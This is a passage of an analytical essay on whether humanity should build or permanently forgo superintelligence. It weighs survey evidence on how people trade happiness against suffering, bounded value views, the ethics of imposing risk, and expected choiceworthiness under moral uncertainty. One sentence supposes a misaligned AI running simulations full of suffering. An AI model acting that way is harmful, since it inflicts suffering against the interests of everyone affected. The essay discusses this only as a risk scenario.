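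The five conditions are only an illustration, and real ones would not be independent. A society wise enough to protect artificial minds would presumably do well on the others too, so multiplying the probabilities understates the chance of meeting all five. Failing one condition may also lead to a merely disappointing future, so the argument supports a lower estimate of expected happiness more clearly than a higher estimate of expected suffering.

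DiGiovanni considers it unlikely that our descendants would relieve more suffering in the universe than they caused. But he also points out in the guide that potentially billions of planets in the Milky Way could sustain life, and that the lack of visible alien civilizations doesn't rule out alien animals. This weakens Gloor's inference from an empty-looking sky. If such animals exist, relinquishment leaves them without help, but a civilization able to rescue them could also spread wildlife to planets that had none.

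Pilz, Bergman and colleagues wrote for a contest in finding flaws. They began with little background in the subject and committed to the critical side before doing most of their research. They describe ways survival could turn out worse than extinction, such as a misaligned AI that runs simulations full of suffering. But the team member who wrote that section ultimately disagrees with its overall argument. This author thinks that the answer depends on the extreme futures and that agents who optimize for value are much more likely than agents who optimize for its opposite. The main doubt is that humanity may be more likely than the average species to build a misaligned AI.

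Both sides are arguing about whether the future meets a lower standard than the one in the running example. A classical utilitarian needs the future to contain only slightly more happiness than suffering, while someone who gives suffering a weight of 10 needs more than ten times as much happiness as suffering. That person could accept everything Brauner and Grosse-Holz say about the balance of happiness and suffering and still not know whether the future meets the higher standard. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also compare humanity's survival with its extinction. Relinquishment keeps humanity alive, so their argument supports building superintelligence only to the extent that the good they foresee requires it.

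### How people trade happiness against suffering

Evidence about weights is easier to collect, because researchers can ask people. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports the most careful studies, mostly of Americans recruited online. The first study divided 474 participants into two groups. One group was asked to imagine a world where everyone was either extremely happy, with feelings like falling in love, or extremely unhappy, with feelings like being tortured, and to say what percentage of people had to be happy for that world to be better than no world at all. The other group answered the same question about the share of happy time in each person's life. Both groups gave an average of about 75%, or three parts happiness to one part suffering.

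Participants may have thought torture more intense than falling in love, in which case the ratio reflects a belief about amounts, like Clara's, and not a moral weight. To test this, Caviola and colleagues told another 278 people that the happiness and suffering were both mild and equally intense, and that the people living those lives would regard an hour of each as neutral overall. The average fell to about 61%, or roughly 1.5 to 1. The most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%, as a classical utilitarian would. So participants seem, on average, to give suffering some extra weight on purely moral grounds, but the extra weight is modest, at least for mild suffering, and over a third of these participants showed none.

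Another of their studies gives a reason to distrust all of these ratios. They showed 356 people a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the greatest bliss), with −1 and +1 as very mild feelings. Different groups then judged worlds with different combinations of these feelings. The last column below shows the suffering weights implied by their average answers, counting mild feelings as 1 and extreme ones as 100.

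| Happy people | Unhappy people | Required share of happy people | Ratio | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72% | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 65% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82% | 4.5 | 0.045 |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 62% | 1.6 | about 160 |

A classical utilitarian who took the scale literally would require 99% happy people in the third row and 1% in the fourth. The participants' answers shifted in the right direction, but by much too little. Taken literally, they imply that suffering matters far less than happiness in one case and far more in another. The participants were probably picking a percentage that sounded like a decent majority. A weight inferred from one such question will not predict the answer to the next, let alone judgements about astronomical futures.

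The wording of the question changes the answers as much as the intensity does. In a pilot study, Caviola's team described a possible new world in which 10 people would generally suffer, and asked participants how many generally happy people it would need before they would push a button to create it. Contestabile reports a median answer of 1,000, or 100 to 1. He suggests that people may accept a world that already exists but be unwilling to bring about its suffering themselves, or that the responsibility may make them imagine the victims more vividly. The first explanation involves a moral rule about actions, which does not belong in w. But building superintelligence is also an action, so 100 to 1 may be closer to the judgement some people would make about it.

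Some people say they would not trade extreme suffering for happiness at any ratio. In 2015 Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, asked 99 people how many extra years of happy, youthful life they would want in return for burning in flames for one minute. Reducing Suffering's *A small Mechanical Turk survey on ethics and animal welfare* reports that almost half would not accept any number of years. Tomasik lists several flaws in the question. He did not say that the genie offering the deal was trustworthy or that the burns would heal, and the highest band of answers ran from 15 years to a trillion trillion trillion years. Some people may also have refused because they did not want a very long life.

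The refusals are even more common when one person suffers for another's pleasure. Caviola and colleagues describe a pilot study by the psychologists Rozin and Royzman, in which 14 participants could press a button that gave one person a minute of intense pain and ten other people a minute of similarly intense pleasure. Nobody would press it, and all but one said that no number of beneficiaries would change their mind. When the pleasure went to just one other person but lasted longer, the shortest duration anyone named as enough was 800 minutes. With only 14 participants, the study shows little more than that the intuition exists.

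Aaron Bergman, one of Pilz's co-authors, defends refusal as a considered position. He imagines a perfectly rational and self-interested being who knows exactly what each experience feels like, and argues that it would turn down a week of the worst torture whatever the reward. He thinks we should trust this intuition unless someone has a compelling argument that enough happiness can offset any harm. The best-known candidate is Karnofsky's argument that a small enough chance of something horrible is worth taking for a modest benefit. Bergman answers that Karnofsky's example, a tiny chance of dying young, involves losing something good, whereas torture adds something terrible. That is a fair criticism of the example, but drivers also accept a tiny chance of burning to death in a crash for an evening out, and Bergman needs to explain why that is reasonable if no amount of pleasure could compensate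 for the burning.

The weight people give to suffering relative to happiness may also depend on population size. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites another study by Caviola's team, in which participants compared civilizations that differed only in size. They preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but on average they preferred 1 billion to 10 billion. When the people were unhappy, the preference for the smaller population kept growing as the numbers rose. The essay infers that most people would give even greater priority to preventing misery at astronomical scale. This is a long extrapolation from populations of 10 billion, and some participants may have worried about overcrowding even though the instructions ruled it out. If the pattern is real, it undermines the assumption that additional happiness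 is worth the same however much already exists, and a higher constant weight on suffering would not capture it.

People weigh happiness and suffering more evenly when they consider creating a single person. When 157 participants considered adding one person to a world of a million neutral lives, they thought an extremely happy person improved the world about as much as an extremely unhappy one made it worse. In a study by the economist Dean Spears, only 15% of participants thought that a future child's suffering, but not its happiness, mattered to a couple's decision whether to have the child. So the Asymmetry, which gives the +1 almost no value, has less popular support than the ratios above might suggest.

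### From surveys to credences

Philosophers' answers on normative ethics in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey provide little evidence for setting credences about the weight of suffering. David Bourget and David Chalmers put about 100 questions to professional philosophers, and the answers on normative ethics split roughly evenly among consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. But a consequentialist may have a suffering weight of 1 or 1,000, and a deontologist, who judges acts partly by rules and duties, may use either weight when no rule settles the matter.

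Population ethics is more relevant to the question, and philosophers and the public seem to disagree about it. Caviola and colleagues write that moral philosophers generally find it intuitive that adding a happy life is neutral, whereas participants in their research thought it an improvement. People may also find a claim intuitive but reject it after considering its consequences.

Even a perfectly worded poll would measure the share of respondents who accept a view, which can differ from their average credence in it. Suppose 30% of philosophers accept a suffering-focused view, each with 60% confidence. The poll result would be 30% however confident the other 70% are that the view is false, but the average credence would vary. If they give the view a credence of 10%, the average is 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 25%. If they give it 40%, the average is 46%.

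Adopting the average credence of surveyed philosophers as one's own makes sense for a person who thinks the respondents are all equally reliable, reached their views independently and know everything that the person knows. But philosophers share teachers and reading lists, so a hundred who agree provide much less evidence than a hundred independent judgements. Someone who has studied the arguments may also have good reason to depart from the average.

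The arguments do give reason to avoid very high confidence in any one view. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that several principles of population ethics, each very hard to deny, cannot all be true. DiGiovanni uses a related case, which compares a world of very happy people and no suffering with a world that contains a larger number of people in pure agony plus an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. Classical utilitarians must call the second world better if that population is large enough. Someone who gives suffering a finite weight of 100 must reach the same conclusion once there are a hundred times as many barely good lives. Lexical views can avoid this result, but their defenders still have to justify the threshold.

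Each side can also explain away the other's intuitions. Critics of suffering-focused views say that nobody can imagine an astronomical amount of happiness, so our intuitions undervalue it. Defenders of these views reply that evolution would have favored creatures who thought life was worth its pain, and that people avoid saying gloomy things in public. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is a basis for deciding how much to change our credences. A careful person could place 10% or 50% credence in suffering-focused views as a group, and would still have to divide it between a weight of 10, a weight of 100 and a lexical view.

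The table gathers the ranges that people have defended, or that follow from the evidence above.

| Input | Range | Effect on w* |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of astronomical suffering if someone builds superintelligence | From much less likely than extinction to not much less likely; no well-supported number | A higher probability lowers it |
| Suffering in a bad future, compared with happiness in a good one | From a tiny fraction to several times as much | More suffering lowers it |
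| Expected happiness compared with expected suffering | From about 1.5 to 1, if the future resembles human life today, to overwhelmingly good | A higher ratio usually raises it |
| Cost of producing pain compared with pleasure | Equal for freely designed minds, or pain cheaper | Cheaper pain lowers it |
| Astronomical suffering under relinquishment | From none to more than building would cause | More suffering raises it, until building no longer adds any |
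| Suffering weight, w | About 1.5 to 3 for existing worlds and 100 for creating one; almost half refuse any trade in one small survey | None; w is what a person compares with w* |
| Credence in suffering-focused views | Surveys don't settle it | None; it matters once a person combines views |

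## Common-sense and mixed value views

A person who cares about suffering, about happiness up to a point, and about what people may impose on one another holds a mixed view, and can be sure of all of it. Ben, in the running example, instead splits his credence between two simple views and needs some way to compare them. Someone with a mixed view has already settled how its parts trade off, so the view implies one verdict on building superintelligence, with no moral uncertainty to account for.

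The common-sense view is often mixed in this way. Its holders think a future of modest size already achieves most of what matters, so they reject assigning relinquishment a value of zero.

### A ceiling on value

On a bounded view, value has a ceiling, and more good things add less and less as a future approaches it. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) motivate this view with a choice between a guaranteed "common-sense utopia" and a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and otherwise extinction. The utopia has a hundred billion people at any time, wonderfully happy and free, with no war and minimal suffering among animals or digital minds. Many people would choose the utopia. But if value grows in proportion to the resources a civilization uses well, the gamble is vastly better, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach and the utopia needs only one solar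 system.

In an example about combining views, Moorhouse and MacAskill give common-sense utopia a value of 0.8 on a bounded view, with the best feasible future at 1 and extinction at 0. They define these values by gambles, so 0.8 means that a guaranteed common-sense utopia is exactly as good as an 80% chance of the best feasible future and a 20% chance of extinction.

The invented function f(x) = 4x / (4x + 1) has the right shape. Here x is the amount of good in a future, and one unit is the amount in common-sense utopia. One unit gives a value of 4/5 = 0.8, two units give 8/9 ≈ 0.89, and billions of units give almost exactly 1.

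### The example with relinquishment at 0.8

Suppose that relinquishment leads to common-sense utopia, and leave everything else in the example as it was:

- Building: 0.60 × 1 + 0.38 × 0 + 0.02 × (−1) = 0.58
- Relinquishment: 0.80

Relinquishment scores 0.22 higher than building, even though suffering has no extra weight. If we move the suffering outcome's 2% to extinction, building scores 0.60, still below relinquishment's 0.80. The break-even weight is (0.60 − 0.80) / 0.02 = −10, so building would match relinquishment only for a person who counted suffering as good.

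Most of the gap comes from the combination of the ceiling and the risk of extinction. Building would win if either were removed, because flourishing would have a probability of 0.98 and building would score 0.96 without the risk of extinction, and relinquishment would again score near zero without the ceiling. With the risk of astronomical suffering fixed at 2%, this person builds only if flourishing has a probability above 82%. Better evidence about extinction could therefore change their decision much more easily than better evidence about astronomical suffering.

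The score of zero for extinction is also questionable. Moorhouse and MacAskill define extinction as an outcome in which humanity dies out and no morally valuable successor replaces it. If AIs replaced humanity and led good lives, an impartial person would give that outcome some positive value, v. Building would then be worth 0.58 + 0.38v, which exceeds 0.80 when v is above about 0.58. Someone who values the human species for its own sake would reject this correction.

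The 0.8 for relinquishment is generous too, since common-sense utopia is far better than the present world and humanity might never get there without superintelligence. Building is better if the relinquished future is worth less than 0.58. On the invented function, 0.58 corresponds to about 0.35 units, so relinquishment needs to achieve only about a third of the good in common-sense utopia to match building. A civilization that forgoes superintelligence could also destroy itself in another way. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects the background risk of an existential catastrophe to increase as other powerful technologies appear. If such a catastrophe had a 27.5% chance of ending the relinquished future before it achieved much, relinquishment would be worth 0.80 × 0.725 = 0.58, the same as building.

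### What the ceiling covers

Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a ceiling on the value of the whole universe would hardly affect human decisions. The universe is probably so large that humanity can change its total value only slightly, and the value curve is almost straight over such a small change. On the invented function, if a million units of good existed elsewhere, adding 1,000 units would be worth about 1,000 times as much as adding one. Relinquishment would again be worth almost nothing compared with a flourishing future.

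*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) proves a related result for variable-value views, which multiply a function of people's average welfare by a function of their number, so that extra people can matter less as the population grows. If an enormous population with average welfare c already exists, such a view ranks our options by adding up how far each new life's welfare is above or below c, so extra lives no longer matter less as more are added. If most lives elsewhere are miserable, c is negative, and adding slightly less miserable lives counts as an improvement.

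Some curves avoid the problem. One is 1 − 0.2^x, which also gives 0.8 for one unit. With this curve, any good that exists elsewhere reduces the value of all of humanity's options by the same factor, so relinquishment is still worth 80% as much as flourishing. But a person would need a reason to choose this curve over others.

Another way out is to put the ceiling only on what humanity adds, but this can favor the option with worse prospects for the universe as a whole. Suppose the rest of the universe contains either no good or one unit, with equal probability. Option A adds one unit in either case, so the total will be 1 or 2. Option B adds 2 units if the rest is empty and 0.1 if it isn't, so the total will be 2 or 1.1. B offers better prospects, yet A scores 0.80 on this view and B only (0.89 + 0.29) / 2 = 0.59. Someone could coherently answer that they care about what humanity contributes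 and not about the total, but they would give up some of the impartiality that makes astronomical futures seem important.

### Adding good and bad separately, or netting them first

When a future contains both happiness and suffering, a bounded view can apply its function in two ways. With separate totals, it scores the goods, scores the bads and subtracts, giving f(goods) − f(bads). With a joint total, it nets the amounts first and gives f(goods − bads). Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future that has 10 units of good and 1 of bad with one that has 5 units of good and no bad. On the invented function:

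- Separate totals: 0.98 − 0.80 = 0.18 for the first future, and 0.95 for the second.
- Joint total: f(9) = 0.97 for the first future, and f(5) = 0.95 for the second.

A view that totals goods and bads separately is extremely sensitive to small shares of suffering. A civilization spread over billions of galaxies scores almost 1, the upper limit, for its goods. If it also contains as much misery as common-sense utopia contains happiness, it loses 0.8 and ends up at about 0.2, far worse than the utopia on its own. The loss is this large because the suffering is still on the steep part of the curve, where each addition matters much more than it does on the flat part that the happiness has reached. Moorhouse and MacAskill think separate totals are the more natural approach, and conclude that one star system's worth of suffering would prevent a civilization around every reachable star from achieving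 even half of the best feasible value.

A joint total removes this sensitivity but produces abrupt reversals. A million galaxies of happiness and a million galaxies of equally intense misery net to zero. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would raise the value of the whole universe from 0 to 0.8, and adding a single unit of misery instead would lower it to −0.8. It is hard to believe that a few planets among two million galaxies could determine whether the universe is wonderful or terrible. A variable-value view avoids the reversal, because one more happy planet barely changes the average. But if its ceiling covers the whole universe, it faces the problem of the enormous background population.

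The choice between separate and joint totals can change the verdict on superintelligence. Suppose the relinquished future contains a tenth as much suffering as happiness:

| Suffering inside the good futures | Building, separate | Relinquishment, separate | Building, joint | Relinquishment, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 units if humanity relinquishes | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
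| The same, plus 1 unit in the flourishing future | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

In the second row, a modest amount of suffering makes building the better option on separate totals, but not on a joint total. The figure of a tenth may be optimistic. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the suffering caused by animal farming may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries. If the relinquished future contained as much suffering as happiness, it would be worth zero on either method, and building would be better.

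The second row, however, is still biased against relinquishment because it leaves serious suffering out of the flourishing future. The third row adds one unit of suffering, a tiny share for a civilization that size, and relinquishment again comes out ahead on separate totals. This method compares the absolute amount of suffering in each future, so it favors the smaller one unless the larger civilization can keep its share of suffering extremely low.

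### A ceiling without a floor

These calculations also set a floor of −1 on value. Once a future is close to that floor, further suffering barely lowers its value. The first unit of misery lowers value by 0.8, and a billion more lower it by only 0.2 in total. On a view with a floor, a little extra happiness could therefore outweigh a vast amount of extra misery. For this reason, Moorhouse and MacAskill regard views with separate totals and no meaningful floor as perhaps the least implausible of the bounded views.

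Without a floor, though, one bad future can outweigh every good one. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustration, a view with a ceiling of 1 and no floor gives the worst feasible future a value of −10,000. If the 2% risk is a risk of that future, building is worth 0.60 − 200 = −199.4. Relinquishment, at 0.8, and extinction, at 0, are both much better. If relinquishment carried even a 1-in-12,500 chance of the same future, it would be worth about zero, and with any greater chance extinction would be the best of the three. People who started from the wish to keep a decent world could therefore end up ranking its destruction first. They would presumably add a rule against killing, which would stop them from acting on the ranking but wouldn't change it.

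MacAskill proposes another kind of bounded view in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), which grew out of joint work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. On this view variety matters, because each near-copy of an experience adds less than the one before. Every kind of experience therefore has its own ceiling, and the view totals good and bad experiences separately. Coming close to the overall ceiling would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. A ceiling favors relinquishment only if it is low, and an Earth-sized future is nowhere near this one, so relinquishment is again worth about zero in comparison.

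MacAskill leaves open how to treat suffering. One option is to set the floor on value further below zero than the ceiling is above it. If the floor were at −30 and the bad future reached it, building would be worth 0.60 − 0.02 × 30 = 0, so the result now depends on the depth of the floor, as it did on the suffering weight before. With such a floor, some large and varied population of suffering lives would be so bad that no number of happy lives could make up for it, which is a weak form of the lexical view. Any floor also brings back the problem that additional suffering can count for very little. If an enormous amount of similar misery already exists, adding more of it together with one life barely worth living can count as an improvement. MacAskill considers the treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against his own proposal.

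### Imposing risks without consent

A mixed view can also include limits on how people may pursue good outcomes. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, uses the ethics of risk to argue for such a limit, without relying on a general theory such as utilitarianism. He argues that imposing a risk on somebody always needs a justification, and that it isn't enough for others to gain more than the victim stands to lose. The risk is harder to justify when the possible harm is extreme, when the people exposed have not consented, and when somebody else gets the benefit. It is harder still if the benefit is "pure", meaning it doesn't reduce anything bad.

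In his example, a driver taking a passenger to the hospital may hurry, slightly increasing the danger to pedestrians, if the passenger needs urgent treatment to avoid chronic pain. The driver may not impose the same danger merely to make somebody's pleasure more intense.

Knutsson applies this to plans for settling space and creating vast numbers of happy beings. A happy life that would not otherwise have existed may count as a pure benefit, since nobody would be worse off without it. The people who would suffer if things went badly can't consent to the risk. They also get no chance of the happy life in exchange, because the good and bad futures would almost certainly contain different individuals. He concludes that measures to create happiness should generally not increase the risk of severe suffering on a large scale.

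Building superintelligence to reach the +1 future would break that rule, since in the example it adds a 2% risk of astronomical suffering. The rule applies even if building has the higher score. If the relinquished future were worth only 0.50, building would score 0.08 higher, but someone with Knutsson's scruples could still refuse. He doesn't say how large a risk is too large, so his argument doesn't yield a threshold comparable to w*. The argument also doesn't depend on his further doubt that positive value exists.

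The argument also applies to having children, because every generation that does so exposes some of them to terrible suffering without their consent. Knutsson acknowledges this, and notes that not creating people is an exceptionally effective way to spare them from disaster. He considers involuntary extinction a very great harm because it is a mass death, so his position doesn't recommend killing anyone. But it supports a peaceful, voluntary end to humanity at least as strongly as it supports forgoing superintelligence. Anyone who wants humanity to continue has to explain why the ordinary risks of being born are acceptable and a 2% risk of astronomical suffering is not. One answer is that astronomical suffering is far greater in scale and severity, but then the argument depends on the amount of risk and not only on consent.

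### The cost to people alive now

Relinquishment also harms people without their consent. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, and he expects that a superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse aging. At that rate, about 620 million people, roughly 7.5% of everyone alive, would die during a ten-year delay. Relinquishment is permanent, so everyone now alive would die at roughly the ages people do now. Superintelligence would not be a pure benefit for them, because it could save them from death, as a hospital could save the passenger who needs one.

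A classical utilitarian can treat these deaths as negligible, but on the common-sense view they matter a great deal. Someone who cares mainly about living individuals may therefore have reason to build superintelligence, even if someone who cares mainly about the survival of the human species does not.

Bostrom's simplest model compares never building superintelligence with building it at once. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without it, and 1,400 years if it succeeds and keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If x is the probability that it kills everyone immediately, building it increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means when x is below about 97%. In the running example, a 60% chance of success gives an expected 0.60 × 1,400 = 840 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the expectation would be 0.60 × 60 =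 36 years, less than the 40 people would have without it. The case for building it for the sake of people alive today therefore depends on a large extension of life, which nobody has yet shown to be possible.

The ceiling on value can also apply within a life. Bostrom observes that few people would bet their lives on a coin flip that could double their remaining years, and he allows for this with a mild curve from health economics. Without discounting the future, the curve makes 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40, which lowers the cut-off only to about 93%. A person would refuse in the example only if their ceiling were much lower, so that the next 40 years were worth more than 60% of the full 1,400.

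The model also leaves out fates worse than death. Suppose that in the 2% outcome people alive now suffered for 1,400 years instead of dying. With a suffering weight of w, building superintelligence would be worth 840 − 28w happy years per person, compared with 40 without it, so the break-even weight would be about 29. This is close to the 30 in the original example, even though the calculation ignores everyone not yet born.

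In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic objected that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that the paper's standpoint could be one component of a more plausible, complex view, and that he doesn't endorse it as the whole truth. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom finds the accelerationist conclusion abhorrent in present circumstances. By Bostrom's reasoning, older people generally have more to gain from an early launch, but Haggstrom, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

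Knutsson's hospital example helps show the limits of the appeal to the living. The hurried drive is acceptable because it adds only a little danger for pedestrians, but a 2% chance of astronomical suffering is not a small danger. He also points out that some ways of reducing illness create hardly any risk for others. Ordinary medicine is slower and may never defeat aging, but it doesn't expose future minds to torment. Bostrom's comparison of building superintelligence to risky heart surgery fits people who share both the danger and the cure, but not future victims, who would bear the danger after the patients had received the benefit.

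The claim that failing to rescue people is less serious than endangering them would be a weak defense of relinquishment. To relinquish superintelligence permanently, governments would have to keep stopping everyone who tried to build it, including people who wanted to use it to save their own lives. Knutsson raises a similar idea about omissions, using the decision not to have a child, but he doesn't rely on it.

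## Averaging across views by expected choiceworthiness

Someone who divides their credence among several moral views has no single weight to compare with the break-even weight, w*. They can average the value of building across those views, as in the calculation that gave Ben +0.268. That calculation used a value of +1 for the flourishing future on both of his views, and the verdict can depend almost entirely on this assumption.

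### The rule and its rationale

Philosophers call this average an option's expected choiceworthiness. The choiceworthiness of an option, on a given view, is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. If a person has credence C₁ in one view, C₂ in another, and so on, the expected choiceworthiness of option A is

EC(A) = C₁ × CW₁(A) + C₂ × CW₂(A) + …

and the rule is to choose the option for which this number is highest. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend it as the default for cases in which the average is well defined. They want to know what a rational and conscientious person would do given their doubts, which may differ from what the true moral view requires.

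The rationale is an analogy with ordinary risk. In one example, Julia could speed round a blind corner to get to work a little earlier. She thinks it unlikely that anyone is crossing the road, but if somebody is, she will severely injure them. Almost everyone agrees that she should slow down, because the possible harm is so much greater than the likely benefit. If stakes matter as well as probabilities when people are unsure of the facts, it is hard to see why they shouldn't matter when people are unsure about morality. People also can't always tell whether their doubts about how bad torture is concern ethics or how minds work, and the averaging rule doesn't require them to.

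Averaging can do better than the obvious alternative, which is to act on whichever view seems most likely. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, gives an example. Jenny has 51% credence in one theory and 49% in another. Option A is worth 100 on the first theory and −100 on the second, option B is worth −100 and 100, and option C is worth 99 on both. If Jenny acted on the theory she finds more likely, she would choose A. The averages are 2 for A, −2 for B and 99 for C, so averaging would lead her to choose C, which is surely better.

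Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology*, add that the favorite view depends on how finely a person divides the views. Suppose Dan has 40% credence in classical utilitarianism, 30% in a view that gives suffering a weight of 50, and 30% in one that gives it a weight of 100. His favorite is classical utilitarianism, so he builds. If he groups the other two together as "suffering-focused", that becomes his favorite view at 60%, and he relinquishes even though his beliefs haven't changed.

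Averaging avoids this problem, but it requires numbers from each view, or at least ratios between differences in value, and the numbers must be comparable across views. A flat prohibition on imposing risks provides no such numbers, and a lexical view would introduce infinite ones into the sum. MacAskill and colleagues set both difficulties aside when they apply the rule to practical questions.

### Why doubt adds weight to suffering

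One of those applications concerns suffering. On some plausible moral views, relieving suffering matters more than promoting happiness, and on others, including classical utilitarianism, they matter equally. MacAskill and colleagues think there is no reasonable view on which relieving suffering matters less. If so, someone who averages across views should give suffering some extra weight, even if they are fairly confident that classical utilitarianism is true. The same reasoning supports giving extra weight to the badly off over the well off, and to friends over strangers, because in each case reasonable views either favor the first group or treat both equally.

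The argument doesn't show how much extra weight to give suffering. Suppose someone has 10% credence in a view that gives suffering a weight of 100 and 90% credence in classical utilitarianism, which gives it a weight of 1. If happiness is worth the same on both views, the average weight on suffering is 10.9, and building superintelligence still has a positive expected value of 0.60 − 0.02 × 10.9 ≈ +0.38. In the running example, forgoing it would be better only if the average weight were above 30.

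The premise that nobody reasonable gives suffering less weight than happiness fits public opinion fairly well. Participants in surveys by Caviola's team mostly gave suffering as much weight as happiness or more, apart from one set of answers that implied a weight below 1 only if taken literally. The philosopher Rozendal also considers it unreasonable to give creating happiness more weight than creating suffering.

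But a future may also contain knowledge, art and achievement, which perfectionists value for their own sake. A perfectionist could think a flourishing civilization worth far more than the pleasure in it, without thinking astronomical suffering any worse than a classical utilitarian does. MacAskill and colleagues also argue that uncertainty about whether these goods matter in themselves should raise their expected value, because no theory of wellbeing implies that knowledge in itself makes a life worse, and no reasonable view implies that great art is bad in itself. If someone has 20% credence that such goods triple the value of the flourishing future, its expected contribution rises from 0.60 to 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 1.80 = 0.84, and w* rises from 30 to 42. So even if the premise about suffering is true, moral uncertainty as a whole can make relinquishment harder to justify.

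The premise also has to exclude the opposite view almost completely. Suppose someone has 30% credence in a view that gives suffering a weight of 100 and 70% in classical utilitarianism, with happiness valued equally on both views. Building has an average value of −0.014, so they narrowly favor relinquishing. If one percentage point moves from classical utilitarianism to a view on which suffering is as bad as before but happiness counts a hundred times as much, building is worth 60 − 0.02 = 59.98 on that view, and the average rises to +0.58. For someone who averages, the premise that hardly anyone could believe this view is therefore too weak. They need a reason to put their credence in it far below 1%, or to reject the scale on which it has such large stakes.

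### Interaction effects

MacAskill and colleagues warn against drawing practical conclusions from one such argument in isolation. In their main example, several philosophers had reasoned that eating meat might be gravely wrong while avoiding it is certainly permissible, so anyone in doubt should avoid it. But someone unsure about eating meat should also be unsure about population ethics. If it is good to create animals with lives worth living, then buying beef from reasonably happy cows may be good, and refusing to buy it may be wrong. And if avoiding meat costs an extra $1.53 a week, that money could, over forty years, do about as much good as saving a life in a poor country. Vegetarianism may still be the better choice, at least over eating factory-farmed chicken, but that depends on how a person's credences in these views compare.

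These interaction effects are at least as strong in the decision about superintelligence. Relinquishment looks like the cautious option if the only doubt is about how bad suffering is. It looks reckless to someone who gives some credence to the view that failing to save a life is as bad as taking one, and who believes that superintelligence could cure aging. Doubt about whether creating happy people is good favors relinquishment, while doubt about the value of art and knowledge favors building.

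The choice also differs from Julia's at the corner, where slowing down delays her by a few minutes. On classical utilitarianism, relinquishment is an enormous loss because it gives up 0.58 of an astronomically good future. Both options might therefore be gravely wrong, so the familiar advice to avoid possible grave wrongs doesn't help us choose between them.

### Three break-even credences

Suppose a person has credence c in a view with a suffering weight of 100 and credence 1 − c in classical utilitarianism. Relinquishment is worth 0 on both views, and building is worth +0.58 on classical utilitarianism. The suffering weight alone does not determine what building is worth on the other view.

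Compared with what a classical utilitarian believes, a weight of 100 could mean that suffering is a hundred times as bad, or that happiness is a hundredth as good. Both readings give the same weight, but they give different averages:

| View | Flourishing future | Astronomical suffering | Building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | +1 | −1 | 0.60 − 0.02 = +0.58 |
| w = 100, same value of happiness | +1 | −100 | 0.60 − 2.00 = −1.40 |
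| w = 100, same disvalue of suffering | +0.01 | −1 | 0.006 − 0.02 = −0.014 |

The break-even credence, c*, is the value of c at which building averages zero.

If both views assign the same value to happiness, the expected choiceworthiness of building is 0.58 × (1 − c) − 1.40 × c, or 0.58 − 1.98c. This is zero when c = 0.58 / 1.98, or about 29%.

If both views assign the same disvalue to suffering, the expected choiceworthiness of building superintelligence is 0.58 × (1 − c) − 0.014 × c, or 0.58 − 0.594c. This is zero when c = 0.58 / 0.594, about 98%.

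A person unsure which reading is right could split their credence in the suffering-focused view equally between the two. Building is then worth an average of (−1.40 − 0.014) / 2 = −0.707 on that view. If c is their credence in the suffering-focused view, the expected choiceworthiness of building is 0.58 × (1 − c) − 0.707 × c, which is zero when c = 0.58 / 1.287, about 45%.

So somebody with 60% credence in the suffering-focused view would forgo superintelligence under the first and third calculations and build it under the second, even though their weights, credences and probabilities are the same in all three.

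The 45% is closer to 29% than to 98% because the higher-stakes reading dominates the average, contributing 0.70 of the 0.707. MacAskill and colleagues expect this quite generally when people split their credence between two scalings, though they note that it depends on the split. If only a tenth of the suffering-focused credence went to the higher-stakes reading, building would be worth −0.1526 on that view and c* would be about 79%.

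Other weights give other thresholds:

| Suffering weight, w | c*, same value of happiness | c*, same disvalue of suffering | c*, credence split equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 74% | 99% | 85% |
| 100 | 29% | 98% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 2.9% | 97% | 5.6% |

In the column for equal happiness, raising the weight tenfold cuts the threshold to about a tenth, so a person with very little credence in an extreme weight could still have to relinquish because of it. In the column for equal suffering, the threshold barely moves and can never fall below 29/30, or about 97%, because once happiness counts for almost nothing on the suffering-focused view, raising the weight further has almost no effect.

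Rozendal shows the same contrast by averaging the weights themselves. With credence split evenly between weights of 1 and 10, the combined weight is 5.5 if happiness is fixed and about 1.8 if suffering is fixed. When suffering is fixed, 50% credence in classical utilitarianism keeps the combined weight from exceeding 2, however extreme the other view is. Rozendal calls this unfair favoritism towards the total view, the theory that the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. The complaint is understandable, but fixing happiness favors suffering-focused views just as much, since an extreme enough weight can then outweigh almost any credence in classical utilitarianism.

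### The two-envelope problem

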